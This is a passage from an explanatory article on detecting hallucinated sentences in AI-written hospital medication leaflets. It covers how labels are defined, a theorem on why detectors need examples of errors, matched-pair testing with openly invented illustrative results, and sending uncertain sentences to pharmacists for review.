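| ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences | 63 | 195 |

At the usual threshold, the entailment model labeled 94% of the acceptable answers as hallucinated. A detector scored against those labels would do better by flagging correct elaborations than by accepting them. Even at the best threshold, 0.01, the model missed 30% of the wrong answers. ROUGE-L had the opposite fault and missed almost half of the wrong answers.

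These labels affect well-known results. When Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on sentence-length answers, they had GPT-4 decide whether each answer meant the same as the expected one, and did not separately check whether it was true. For longer biographies, they labelled the claims by hand.

Valjakka and colleagues recommend that the makers of a benchmark state whether its labels measure faithfulness or truth, and compare any automatic labels with a small set labelled by people. Those people must apply the intended definition. Two annotators who both reject anything missing from the report will agree about d every time, even though d isn't an error under the hospital's rule. The study covers only short English answers by three small models, and its main labels come from one annotator. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81).

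### Why a detector needs examples of errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that learning only from correct examples fails in most cases, at least in a simplified mathematical setting. The hospital may therefore need to collect examples of errors too, even though it has plenty of approved leaflets for training a detector.

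Karbasi and colleagues start with a list of possible worlds, each of which makes some statements true and the rest false. The detector isn't given the real world. It receives the true statements one at a time, and it can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement. They show that a detector can always succeed only if a program could also work out which world is real from true statements alone. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for most collections of worlds.

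To see the difficulty in a small example, number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world every statement is true, and in each of the others only the statements up to some limit are true. The language model produces every statement. An opponent chooses the order in which the detector sees the true statements and can repeat them.

The opponent shows the number 1 over and over. Since 1 may be the only true number, the detector must at some point answer that the model hallucinates. The opponent then shows 2 until the detector gives that answer again, then 3, and so on without end. Every number appears sooner or later, so every number is true and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely often. (The paper's own example, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, doesn't show this, because the smallest number to appear eventually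 identifies the world.)

Labelled errors remove the difficulty, because a detector that sees every statement marked true or false can succeed for any list of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the example, a single number marked false would prove that the model hallucinates.

For the leaflet, this means that a detector trained only on approved text may be unable to tell a false sentence (e) from a new one (d). The theorem applies only to detectors with no reference to consult, so it doesn't rule out a useful detector that can check a formulary. The positive result doesn't guarantee a good detector, because it sets no limit on how many labelled examples the detector might need. It also assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, which c is not. In practice, when a pharmacist rejects a sentence, the hospital should keep it and record the reason.

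### A test with matched pairs

Saved errors are most useful for testing when each is paired with a fair version. The hospital could take a fact from a report and write two versions that differ in one respect, one fair and one distorted. The detector should accept the fair version and flag the distorted one. The table gives an example of each type of pair, with invented results for 50 pairs of each.

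| Type of rewriting | Honest version | Distorted version | Honest flagged | Distorted flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded number | Attacks fell by about a fifth. | Attacks fell by about a half. | 6 | 47 |
| Combined sentences | Over three months, the drug cut attacks. | Over three years, the drug cut attacks. | 9 | 44 |
| Scope | Adults with moderate asthma had fewer attacks. | Everyone with asthma had fewer attacks. | 3 | 21 |
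| Definition | Tiotropium is a bronchodilator. | Tiotropium is a steroid. | 38 | 45 |

Overall, this detector flags 28% of the honest sentences and 79% of the distorted ones. Going by those averages alone, the hospital would change the pass mark, which would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. The separate rows show two specific faults. The detector flags 76% of correct definitions, so it needs access to the formulary. It also misses more than half of the changes in scope, so it needs a separate question about who took part.

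Strict scoring counts a pair as right only if both verdicts are right. A detector that flags everything or nothing then scores zero, and random guessing at 50/50 scores about 25%. This scoring would have exposed the rule-based entry that did so well in the SimpleText competition without using the source.

Pairs can also show what causes a false alarm. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from acceptable answers and reran the judge, 45 verdicts changed from "hallucinated" to acceptable and 4 changed the other way. If the extra material had made no difference, the changes should have split roughly evenly. The hospital could test definitions the same way, using a sentence such as "Tiotropium, which opens the airways, cut attacks by about a fifth" with and without the definition.

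Four precautions would make the results more trustworthy:

- Try some foolish detectors first, such as one that flags long sentences or one that flags sentences with many new words. If they score nearly as well as the real detector, the pairs contain a clue that has nothing to do with truth.
- Keep all the pairs from one report together, and set some reports aside until the hospital has finished adjusting the detector. Condrey's drop from 0.92 to 0.81 shows how far scores on familiar data can mislead.
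- Include errors that the writing model made by itself. Detectors tend to find planted errors more easily.
- Have two people label each pair before they discuss it, and drop or rewrite pairs on which they can't agree.

Fifty pairs of each type are enough to reveal large faults but not small ones. If a detector flags 5 of 50 honest sentences, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%. If it flags 20 of 200, the range narrows to about 7% to 15%.

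The hospital can't use the pairs to estimate the precision the pharmacist will see, because half of the sentences in them are errors. It should instead have people label a random sample of ordinary leaflet sentences and count how many are wrong, how many are true additions of each type and how many the report supports. It can then multiply each count by the matching flag rate, as in the calculation with 1,000 sentences.

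### Sending unclear sentences to people

A program can accept the sentences it is most confident about and leave the rest to a person, which researchers call selective prediction. Coverage is the share of sentences the program accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted sentences that are errors.

Ding and colleagues tried this on VeriGray by using the judge's labels as a measure of confidence. Sentences the judge labeled explicitly supported ranked highest, followed by those it labeled implicitly supported, then those that depended on outside knowledge. As they required higher ranks for acceptance, the selective risk fell for every judge. GPT-5 with retrieved pages had the best results. It accepted more than 60% of the sentences, and under 4% of those were errors.

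About 15% of VeriGray sentences are errors. Out of 1,000 sentences, a program at these limits would accept 600, including up to 24 errors, and pass the other 400, including about 126 errors, to human reviewers. The reviewers would read 40% of the sentences and see at least 84% of the errors.

That isn't safe enough for a leaflet that nobody else checks. If a program accepted 12 of a leaflet's 20 sentences, and each accepted sentence had a 4% chance of being wrong, there would be a 39% chance of at least one error among them. The hospital's leaflets may contain fewer errors to begin with, which would lower the risk, but the hospital would have to measure this.

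Explanatory text would also lower the coverage. A report can't explicitly support a definition it doesn't contain, so a judge that applied the labels correctly would refer every sentence like d to a person. The formulary lookup reduces the work of reviewing them, because the pharmacist only has to confirm the entry that the program found.

Some sentences need human review for reasons other than low confidence. The hospital's rule already sends conflicting evidence and ambiguous sentences to the pharmacist. The hospital could add any claim for which the search found nothing, and any sentence that gets a different verdict when the judge is run again. The judge can be wrong about a distortion like c even when its confidence is high, so the pharmacist should also see every sentence about how well the drug works.

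A publisher of less risky text might publish the sentences the detector accepts without reading them. It should then regularly check a random sample, because the detector's flags won't reveal errors in sentences it accepted. Finding no errors in 100 sampled sentences is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 sentences without an error.
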